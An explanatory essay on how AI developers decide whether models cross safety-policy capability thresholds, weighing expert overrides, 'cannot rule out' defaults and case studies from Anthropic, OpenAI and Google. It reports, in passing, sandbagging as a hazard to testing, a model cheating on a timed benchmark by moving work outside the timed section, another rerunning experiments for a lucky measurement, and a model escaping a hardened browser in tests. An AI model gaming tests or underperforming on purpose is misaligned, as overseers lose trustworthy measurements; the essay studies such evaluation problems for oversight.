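# Letting expert judgment raise but not lower AI capability determinations

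## How a capability determination is made and where judgment enters

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in an AI developer's safety policy, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches one common threshold if it could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published policies of this general kind. Before or soon after releasing a new model, a developer has to decide whether the model has reached any of the thresholds in its policy, and this official decision is called a capability determination.

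Developers rarely determine a model's capabilities from test scores alone. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practice, developers first run structured tests and then analyse the results using expert judgment and wider context. Experts can reach a different conclusion from the one the test results support. One possible rule for such cases lets experts replace the test-based conclusion with a more cautious one, but never with a less cautious one. What that rule would constrain depends on where in the process people exercise judgment, which is easiest to see in a particular policy.

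### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI systems that do research. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, the threshold covers systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could endanger international security. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because current models are likely to be good at it and the company finds it easier to assess than research in other fields. The other reason is that automated AI research could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat in the policy, including weapons, develops very quickly.

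A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first, substitution, is met if Anthropic determines that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.

The second route is a doubled pace of progress, and it has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

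Here, doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two, which is a much larger change than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer moving at double the pace would make that gain in one year.

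The two conditions require different strengths of evidence. The company must observe or expect the doubling itself, but the cause need only be plausible. When Anthropic revised the wording in July, it deliberately excluded the case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but other factors slow it by as much. The overall pace would then be flat, and the threshold would not be met. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

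Declaring the threshold reached has limited automatic consequences. The measures Anthropic plans to take at this level include ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work (with AI searching them for signs of trouble), and systematic checks of the models' alignment. It separately recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that even users backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with the model or a stolen copy of it. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

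Under the policy, a model over the threshold counts as "highly capable", and some firmer commitments apply. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model must also go to an outside reviewer.

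### From test scores to signature

Suppose that a developer has just trained its strongest model yet and wants to know whether it has reached the AI research threshold.

Someone first has to choose the tests. The easiest method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already cleared, but that seldom helps with a developer's strongest model, which will usually score higher. The next method is to look for a bottleneck, a skill that the dangerous activity requires and the model may lack. Experts decide what the bottlenecks are and what score would show that one remains. No existing test has an established score that shows a model could replace the research staff.

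Anthropic used to fix its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. Any rule about overriding the tests depends on someone having said beforehand what the scores would mean, because otherwise there is no conclusion from the tests to override.

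The evidence for a capability determination is only partly numerical. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, made a preliminary assessment of the model's AI research abilities. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It also used background knowledge about earlier models and a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access.

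Interpreting the results also takes a good deal of judgment. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score may mean only that the test questions had leaked into the training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists checks for most of these problems, but someone still has to decide when the checks are good enough.

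Evidence from staff is even harder to interpret. Employees can say how much faster they work with AI, but the policy concerns the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert one into the other in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these two equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrived at roughly ten times, with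 wide uncertainty. On this model, staff reports of working three times as fast would fall well short of the threshold, though different weights could change that conclusion.

Reviewers with far more access face the same difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence its reviewers saw "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain.

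The last step is the verdict, which Anthropic gives in a Risk Report published every three to six months. Internal subject-matter experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. The company then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and these two make the final decision. They promptly share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. The board's and the Trust's explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

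This procedure doesn't require anyone to compare the final verdict with a result based on the tests alone. The verdict is a judgment about all the evidence together, and informed people can disagree about it. Anthropic found in August 2026 that its models had not reached the threshold, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that they had.

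People use judgment when they choose tests and cutoffs, interpret the results, and make the final determination. They can override the tests only in the last step. A rule that forbids experts to lower a determination below the test result does not stop them from choosing a lenient cutoff beforehand or deciding that an alarming score was an artefact of the testing.

### What the tests can establish by themselves

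The benchmark verdict is based only on test scores and cutoffs that the developer set beforehand. It is "reached" if the scores meet the standard for showing that the capability is present, "not reached" if they meet the standard for showing that it is absent, and "no verdict" if they meet neither.

The third value matters because saturation has made it common. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer show a capability to be absent. One example is METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and that METR therefore gives no precise estimates above that level. A model that can handle 20-hour tasks and one that can handle 200-hour tasks may score about the same on such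 a suite. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Saturation also weakens the doubled-pace route, because a test cannot measure how fast new models are improving if they have no room left to gain on it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its August finding for a similar reason.

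Suppose a developer tests a new model on 50 research tasks, having announced beforehand that a model solving fewer than 30 has not reached the threshold. The model solves 47. The test is now saturated, and the developer has to decide what to conclude from the result.

One answer is that a high score supports no verdict. Any model able to replace the research staff would solve most of the tasks in the suite, so a model that fails them cannot replace the staff. But solving 47 short, well-defined tasks is far from enough to show that a model can replace the staff, since the job also includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a project is going wrong. A high score therefore only removes the developer's argument for "not reached".

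The other answer is "reached", because the developer picked 30 as the point beyond which it would no longer feel safe, and the model has passed it. On this reading, the developer should now act as it said it would, even though the tasks are easier than the real job, because the developer knew that when it chose them.

Both readings are in use. The Frontier Model Forum writes that when a model overcomes the known bottlenecks, developers "may implement precautionary safeguards, or include models for further assessments". Developers who take the first option treat the result much like "reached", and those who take the second treat it as "no verdict". The choice affects whether a later expert judgment counts as an override. Suppose the experts look at the model that solved 47 tasks and conclude that it has not reached the threshold. They have overruled the benchmark verdict if it was "reached",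 but if there was no verdict, they have arguably only filled a gap. A developer can settle this only by saying in advance how it will read a score at the ceiling.

### Four regimes and two kinds of error

An upward override replaces the determination based on benchmarks with a more cautious one, and a downward override, or downgrade, replaces it with a less cautious one. A developer can permit both, only upward, only downward, or neither, which gives four regimes. These regimes can lead to different determinations only when tests and experts disagree.

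| Regime | Tests: "not reached"; experts: "reached" | Tests: "reached"; experts: "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Not reached | Reached |
| Two-way | Reached | Not reached |
| Upward-only | Reached | Reached |
| Downward-only | Not reached | Not reached |

With no overrides, the test result always stands. Under a two-way rule with no further conditions, the experts' judgment always decides, so the test results are in effect advice to them. The upward-only rule gives "reached" if either the test result or the experts' judgment is "reached", and the downward-only rule gives it only if both are. On paper, Anthropic's sign-off procedure is closest to the two-way rule, since nothing in it prevents the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer from departing from the scores in either direction. The table leaves out "no verdict". In that case there is nothing to overrule,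 so every regime needs either a default or a person who decides.

Any of the four can produce a wrong answer. A false alarm is a verdict of "reached" for a model below the threshold, and a miss is a verdict of "not reached" for a model that has reached it. The false alarm rate is the share of models below the threshold that get false alarms, and the miss rate is the share of models at or above it that are missed. A developer that called every model "reached" would never miss, but would raise a false alarm on every model below the threshold. After a miss, a model that can automate AI research runs under safeguards meant for a weaker one. After a false alarm, a developer spends money and effort on safeguards it did not yet need, and may needlessly hold back a model.

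These definitions require a fact that makes the verdict right or wrong. For substitution there is one, at least in principle, because the models either could or could not do the research staff's work at that cost. This is less clear for the doubled-pace route, which depends partly on what the company expects and what is plausible. Two careful people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about those.

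Both terms also describe only the verdict, which can be correct even when the evidence for it is poor. Reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of information that had come in since the model's release.

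## How "cannot rule out" works as an upward-only rule

When the evidence is inconclusive about whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, the developer needs a default. Several times, developers have chosen the cautious one and applied the stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. To rule it out, they have to show, to a stated standard of evidence, that the model is below the threshold.

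This default works much like an upward-only rule, because an inconclusive test or an uneasy expert is enough to keep the stronger safeguards in place, but removing them takes strong evidence. How closely it resembles such a rule depends on what counts as strong evidence and who decides whether the developer has it.

### Reversing the usual test

Most statistical tests start from the assumption that there is no effect. Researchers who compare a new drug with a placebo, for example, assume at first that the drug does nothing, and they give up that assumption only if it would make their results very unlikely (conventionally, less than 5% likely). A developer could test its models the same way, assuming that each one is below the threshold until strong evidence shows otherwise. But a small test rarely produces strong evidence, so it would often find no significant sign of a dangerous capability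 even in a dangerous model.

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer starts from the opposite assumption. It chooses a cutoff, the lowest success rate that would worry it, and assumes that the model's true success rate is at least that high. It then runs the test and calculates how likely such a low score would be if the assumption were true. If the probability is below 5%, the developer rejects the assumption and rules the capability out. Otherwise, it keeps the assumption and applies the safeguards. Statisticians often express the same calculation as a one-sided 95% upper bound, roughly the highest true success rate still compatible with the score. The developer can rule the capability out only if this bound is below the cutoff.

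Medical researchers have long used tests of this kind. Suppose a company has a new antibiotic with milder side effects than the standard one, and wants to show that it cures about as many patients. Finding no significant difference between the two isn't enough, because a small trial will usually find none even if the new drug is worse. In a non-inferiority trial, the company therefore starts by assuming that its drug is worse by at least some margin fixed in advance, say ten percentage points, and has to refute that. An equivalence test does the same in both directions. Regulators typically ask the maker of a generic drug to show that the whole confidence interval for how much of it the body absorbs, relative to the original, lies between 80% and 125%. Ruling out a capability is closer to the non-inferiority trial, since it doesn't matter how far below the threshold a model is.

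Capability tests share a weakness with non-inferiority trials, which is that carelessness can help the company whose product is being tested. In a placebo trial, carelessness mostly hurts the company, because patients who skip their pills make the drug look ineffective. But in a non-inferiority trial, if patients in both groups skip their pills, the two drugs look alike, which is the result the company wants. Similarly, anything that lowers the score on a capability test, such as poor prompting or sandbagging, helps the developer rule the capability out. A low score is therefore convincing only if the testers tried hard to elicit the capability.

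### Small tests let the default decide

Suppose the cutoff is a success rate of 50%, and the developer requires the 95% upper bound to fall below it. A model that would solve exactly half of all such tasks has a 2.1% chance of solving five or fewer out of 20, and a 5.8% chance of solving six or fewer. The developer can therefore clear a model only if it solves at most five of the 20 tasks. By the same calculation, the limit for 100 tasks is 41.

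The table shows how often the developer would fail to clear a model whose true success rate is 35%, well below the cutoff, and how often it would wrongly clear a model exactly at the cutoff.

| Tasks in the test | Highest score that rules the capability out | Chance of failing to clear a 35% model | Chance of clearing a 50% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 75% | 2.1% |
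| 50 | 18 | 38% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 41 | 9% | 4.4% |

With 20 tasks, the developer will fail to clear the 35% model about three times in four. The model will typically solve about seven, which puts the upper bound on its true success rate at about 56%, so the developer can't rule out a rate above the cutoff. If the model solves 35 out of 100, the upper bound is about 44% and the developer can clear it. With four tasks or fewer, the developer could never clear any model, because even a model with a true success rate of 50% fails four tasks in a row about 6% of the time.

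If the developer instead assumed that models were below the cutoff and required strong evidence that they were above it, a model would have to solve at least 15 of the 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 65% would fall short about 75% of the time, even though it is above the cutoff. For any score from six to 14 on the 20-task test, the default determines the verdict. On a 100-task test, that happens only for scores from 42 to 58. The choice of default therefore mostly settles the verdict when the test is small, and matters less as the test grows.

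These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the tasks as independent. Tasks in real suites are often similar, so 100 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent tasks. Running the model several times on each task helps only partly, because it measures the model's ability on those tasks more precisely but gives little information about how it would do on others. A bigger test also can't show that the cutoff was in the right place.

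The 5% standard is also a choice. If the developer allowed only a 1% chance of clearing a model at the cutoff, the limit would drop from five successes in 20 tasks to four, and the 35% model would fail to be cleared 88% of the time. How strict to be depends partly on moral and legal views about who should bear the burden of proof.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

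A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained when it announced its decision that a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. The policy therefore already required Anthropic to show that a model did not need ASL-3, rather than requiring proof that it did.

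Anthropic therefore designed most of its tests to rule the capability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes these from rule-in tests, which have a higher bar for success and usually involve trials with human participants. The testers tried to get high scores. Where they could, they used versions of the models without safeguards, gave them search and biology tools, and studied failures to improve the prompts. They also tested snapshots from different points in training and reported every snapshot's scores to the people making the decision.

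In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic measured "uplift" by dividing the assisted score by the unassisted one. It had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 and Opus 4's was 2.53.

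Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the threshold, and all participants had made critical errors in their plans, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule the capability out. A reversed statistical test would probably have led to the same conclusion, because the groups were very small and Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of 13 points. If the unassisted group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the assisted group's 63% would have meant an uplift of 3.15. But Anthropic gave no upper bound for the uplift, so its caution seems to have come from judgment.

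The trial also could hardly have shown that the capability was present. The unassisted group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the assisted group would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

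Other tests pointed in different directions:

- On two long virology tasks, Anthropic would rule the capability out below 50% and rule it in above 80%. Allowed five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17. The cutoff was 27, and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had managed 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.
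- Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action", without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

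Test results were only one reason Opus 4 launched under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the protections were required, and it expected to need practice in refining them. Opus 4 might well have launched under ASL-3 even with somewhat lower scores, so it is a less clear example of a statistical rule being applied.

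It is also unclear how voluntary the decision was. Anthropic presented it as proactive and noted that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the rule it cited in the same announcement required ASL-3 for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls and classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests. It said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It did not specify a test result that would settle this or set a date. Going back to ASL-2 would not have reversed a determination, because Anthropic had never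 found that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

### "Treated as reached" and "declared reached" at OpenAI

Anthropic treated the threshold as reached for Opus 4, meaning it applied the safeguards without finding that the model had the capability. A developer declares a threshold reached when it finds that the model has the capability. OpenAI has done both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability and has two levels for each, High and the more severe Critical. In 2025, OpenAI took "a precautionary approach" and treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent* system card concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is how OpenAI defines High. The *GPT-5* system card uses almost the same wording about GPT-5.

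This wording is vaguer than "cannot rule out" because a company could lack definitive evidence about a model that almost certainly has the capability or one that almost certainly doesn't. The wording doesn't specify how much evidence OpenAI needs before it takes precautions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company is "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. Only the statement about self-improvement is a claim about what the models can do. OpenAI doesn't always keep to this distinction. In August, it described GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, as "assessed at" the High threshold in cybersecurity.

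OpenAI made that remark in an announcement about Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, based on recent test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

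Less than four weeks later, OpenAI declared the threshold reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra discovered and used two unreported vulnerabilities. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on September 3, and its GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) describe Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

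The question could be settled this quickly partly because Astra could attempt the dangerous activity itself on test systems. Anthropic could not have let volunteers build a biological weapon with Opus 4, so it had to rely on written plans, questions and expert opinion. A precautionary verdict may therefore last much longer in biology than in cybersecurity.

The declaration changed less in practice than one might expect, since OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls in August. But it committed the company to a factual claim that could be wrong. If Astra had been below the Critical threshold, the September declaration would have been a false alarm, but the August determination would not, because OpenAI had claimed only that it could not rule the capability out. The precautions would have been just as burdensome, however, so anyone who counts only mistaken declarations will underestimate the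 burden of caution.

### Google's early alarms

Google applies much of its caution before a model reaches a threshold. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one. The alert threshold may depend on test results, expert assessments or other information. It is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

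When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually includes stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This lets experts relax an alert that a model has already triggered, which a strict upward-only rule on alerts would forbid. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, because Google deliberately sets the alerts early, so an alert alone doesn't show that a model has reached the critical level. However, Google could keep moving the threshold as its models improve, and its only stated constraint is that the safety buffer must remain "appropriate".

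The policy also does not generally require Google to rule out a critical level. If Google's assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, the policy treats the model's risk as acceptable. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, described a similar standard in an interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said that Google would not launch a model if it found the model was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had done so yet.

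Google does use the phrase "cannot rule out" for one of its lower thresholds, which it calls Tracked Capability Levels. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Because this uncertainty is part of the definition, treating the level as reached is the same as declaring it reached. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

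Google still has to decide what it can rule out. A commentary on the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately, both for weapons and for loss of control.

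### Judgment can still rule a capability out

Under a strict upward-only rule, experts cannot lower a test verdict. A "cannot rule out" standard prevents weak evidence from lowering it, but does not settle whether expert judgment can count as strong evidence. That question was important in Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, although several of the model's scores were above its cutoffs for ruling out the capability on individual tests. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Anthropic had said that only a score below 50% would rule out the capability, and that a score between 50% and 80% would require further evaluation. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the cutoff was 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Sonnet 4 scored above it, but so did the older Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared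 for ASL-2, and the company considered the test saturated.

Anthropic relied on other evidence to clear Sonnet 4. The model gave an uplift of only 1.70 in the planning trial, and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. This evidence also had gaps. The trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. And if the unassisted group's average had been 15% instead of 25%, which is within the reported margin, the uplift would have been 2.8, at the limit of acceptable risk.

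Anthropic may well have been right about Sonnet 4, since it makes little sense to apply new safeguards because of a test that an older, cleared model also passes. But a strict upward-only rule, applied to each test separately, would have barred the company from setting that result aside. In the same round of testing, Anthropic also used judgment to be more cautious, deciding that Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was too close to 2.8. Its experts could therefore move the verdict both ways, even though the policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe.

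A developer could make "cannot rule out" equivalent to a strict upward-only rule by deciding beforehand which test results count as ruling a capability out. It might require the upper bound on a model's score to be below 50% on a particular set of 100 tasks. Experts could then insist on safeguards for a model that met this requirement, but they could not clear one that didn't.

This would work only while the tests were hard enough. Once models saturated them, the developer would have to treat every strong model as having reached the threshold, however far from it the model was, until someone built harder tests. To clear a model before then, the developer would need experts to argue from other evidence, such as what staff see the model do in their daily work, as developers did for AI research in 2026. But that would give the experts back the power to lower a verdict.

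## Four AI research determinations of 2026, replayed under different rules

Anthropic repeatedly assessed its models against its AI research threshold in 2026. Four of those determinations are documented well enough to ask what a different rule would have produced. Anthropic's verdict was "not reached" in February, April and August, and "reached" in November.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

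When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it was still using an earlier, lower threshold, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had two sets of research tasks for ruling this out, and reported in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 had passed most of their cutoffs.

In the first set, Opus 4.6 had to improve machine-learning code. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. The cutoff was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427-fold with an experimental version. In another task, it made a training program run 34 times faster, against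 a cutoff of four. It missed some cutoffs. For example, a compiler it wrote passed only 66% of the harder test cases, against a cutoff of 90%.

The second set consisted of smaller versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic chose a cutoff of 0.6 so that it could confidently clear any model that scored lower, and wrote that higher scores "would require closer scrutiny". Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

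Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out the threshold, so it relied mainly on an internal survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

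Anthropic then went back to only the last five. It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. Some had doubted, for instance, that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as zero out of 16.

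That count was wrong by one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a "no". METR thought it more accurate to report fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

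The follow-up mattered more than the miscount. If the 16 employees were a random sample of the technical staff, five positive answers would put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would say yes at about 55%. With no positive answers, the bound would be about 17%, or about 26% if the missing answer counts as a yes. The five follow-up conversations therefore cut the bound by more than half in either case. These figures describe how common an opinion was among staff, not how likely it was to be correct.

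The conversations could also only lower the count, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question and set the bar too high. Anthropic had in effect applied a downward-only rule to its evidence before anyone reached a verdict.

### METR's case against the survey, and its agreement with the verdict

METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but they gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Its more serious complaint was that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have ticked the same box, so sixteen people ticking it would not have shown that the chance was low.

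METR also doubted that employees could answer the question well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI changes their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what better scaffolding could get from a model that employees had not used for long. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safeguards that a positive result could trigger, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

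The survey asked only about full automation, so even perfect results would have left a gap. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people kept choosing the research direction. Progress could then become much faster without anyone being fully replaced. The doubled-pace route in Anthropic's newer threshold covers this possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research. It based this mainly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. By the time METR finished its review, the model had been publicly available for months without any credible account of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science, and METR also had its own test results.

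The verdict that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold was therefore probably right, but it had few practical consequences. The policy required two safeguards at this threshold, and Opus 4.6 already had one of them, ASL-3 security. The other was a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold, so that its compliance would not depend on such a difficult and subjective assessment.

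### Claude Mythos Preview and the reason for the upward bend

By April, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it had replaced the old threshold with two new ones. The first covers models that staff rely on heavily and that could do serious damage if they acted against the company. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview met this threshold and believed several earlier models would too. The second covers models that could replace all the research staff or dramatically accelerate progress, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not reached it.

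Anthropic did not use the research task scores for this determination and reported them in the system card only for comparison with older models. Mythos Preview scored 0.65 on the second set of tasks and made the training program run 52 times faster. In some attempts at one task, it cheated by moving the work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and Anthropic discarded those attempts.

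Anthropic next measured the pace of improvement across models. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then divided the recent rate of improvement by an earlier rate. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, the ratio is 1.5.

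Anthropic explained that this measure can rule out AI-driven acceleration but cannot establish it. If progress has not sped up, AI is presumably not speeding it up, but a speedup could have other causes, so it would need investigation.

The index began rising faster at Mythos Preview. In a system card passage posted by the forum user andsoitis, Anthropic attributed the change, as far as it could identify a cause, to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models available at the time. It added that the size of the change varied considerably with the choice of data and method. Outsiders could not check this explanation against the benchmark scores, because scores show how fast models have improved but not why.

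Anthropic based its verdict mainly on its daily experience of using the model. After talking to employees and watching how research was going, the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior staff. The company conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and published a few of the model's failures as examples. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking twice for the facts to be checked. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, many of them on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement.

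Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with them, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. That suspicion is weaker support than February's follow-up, because this time nobody had withdrawn an answer.

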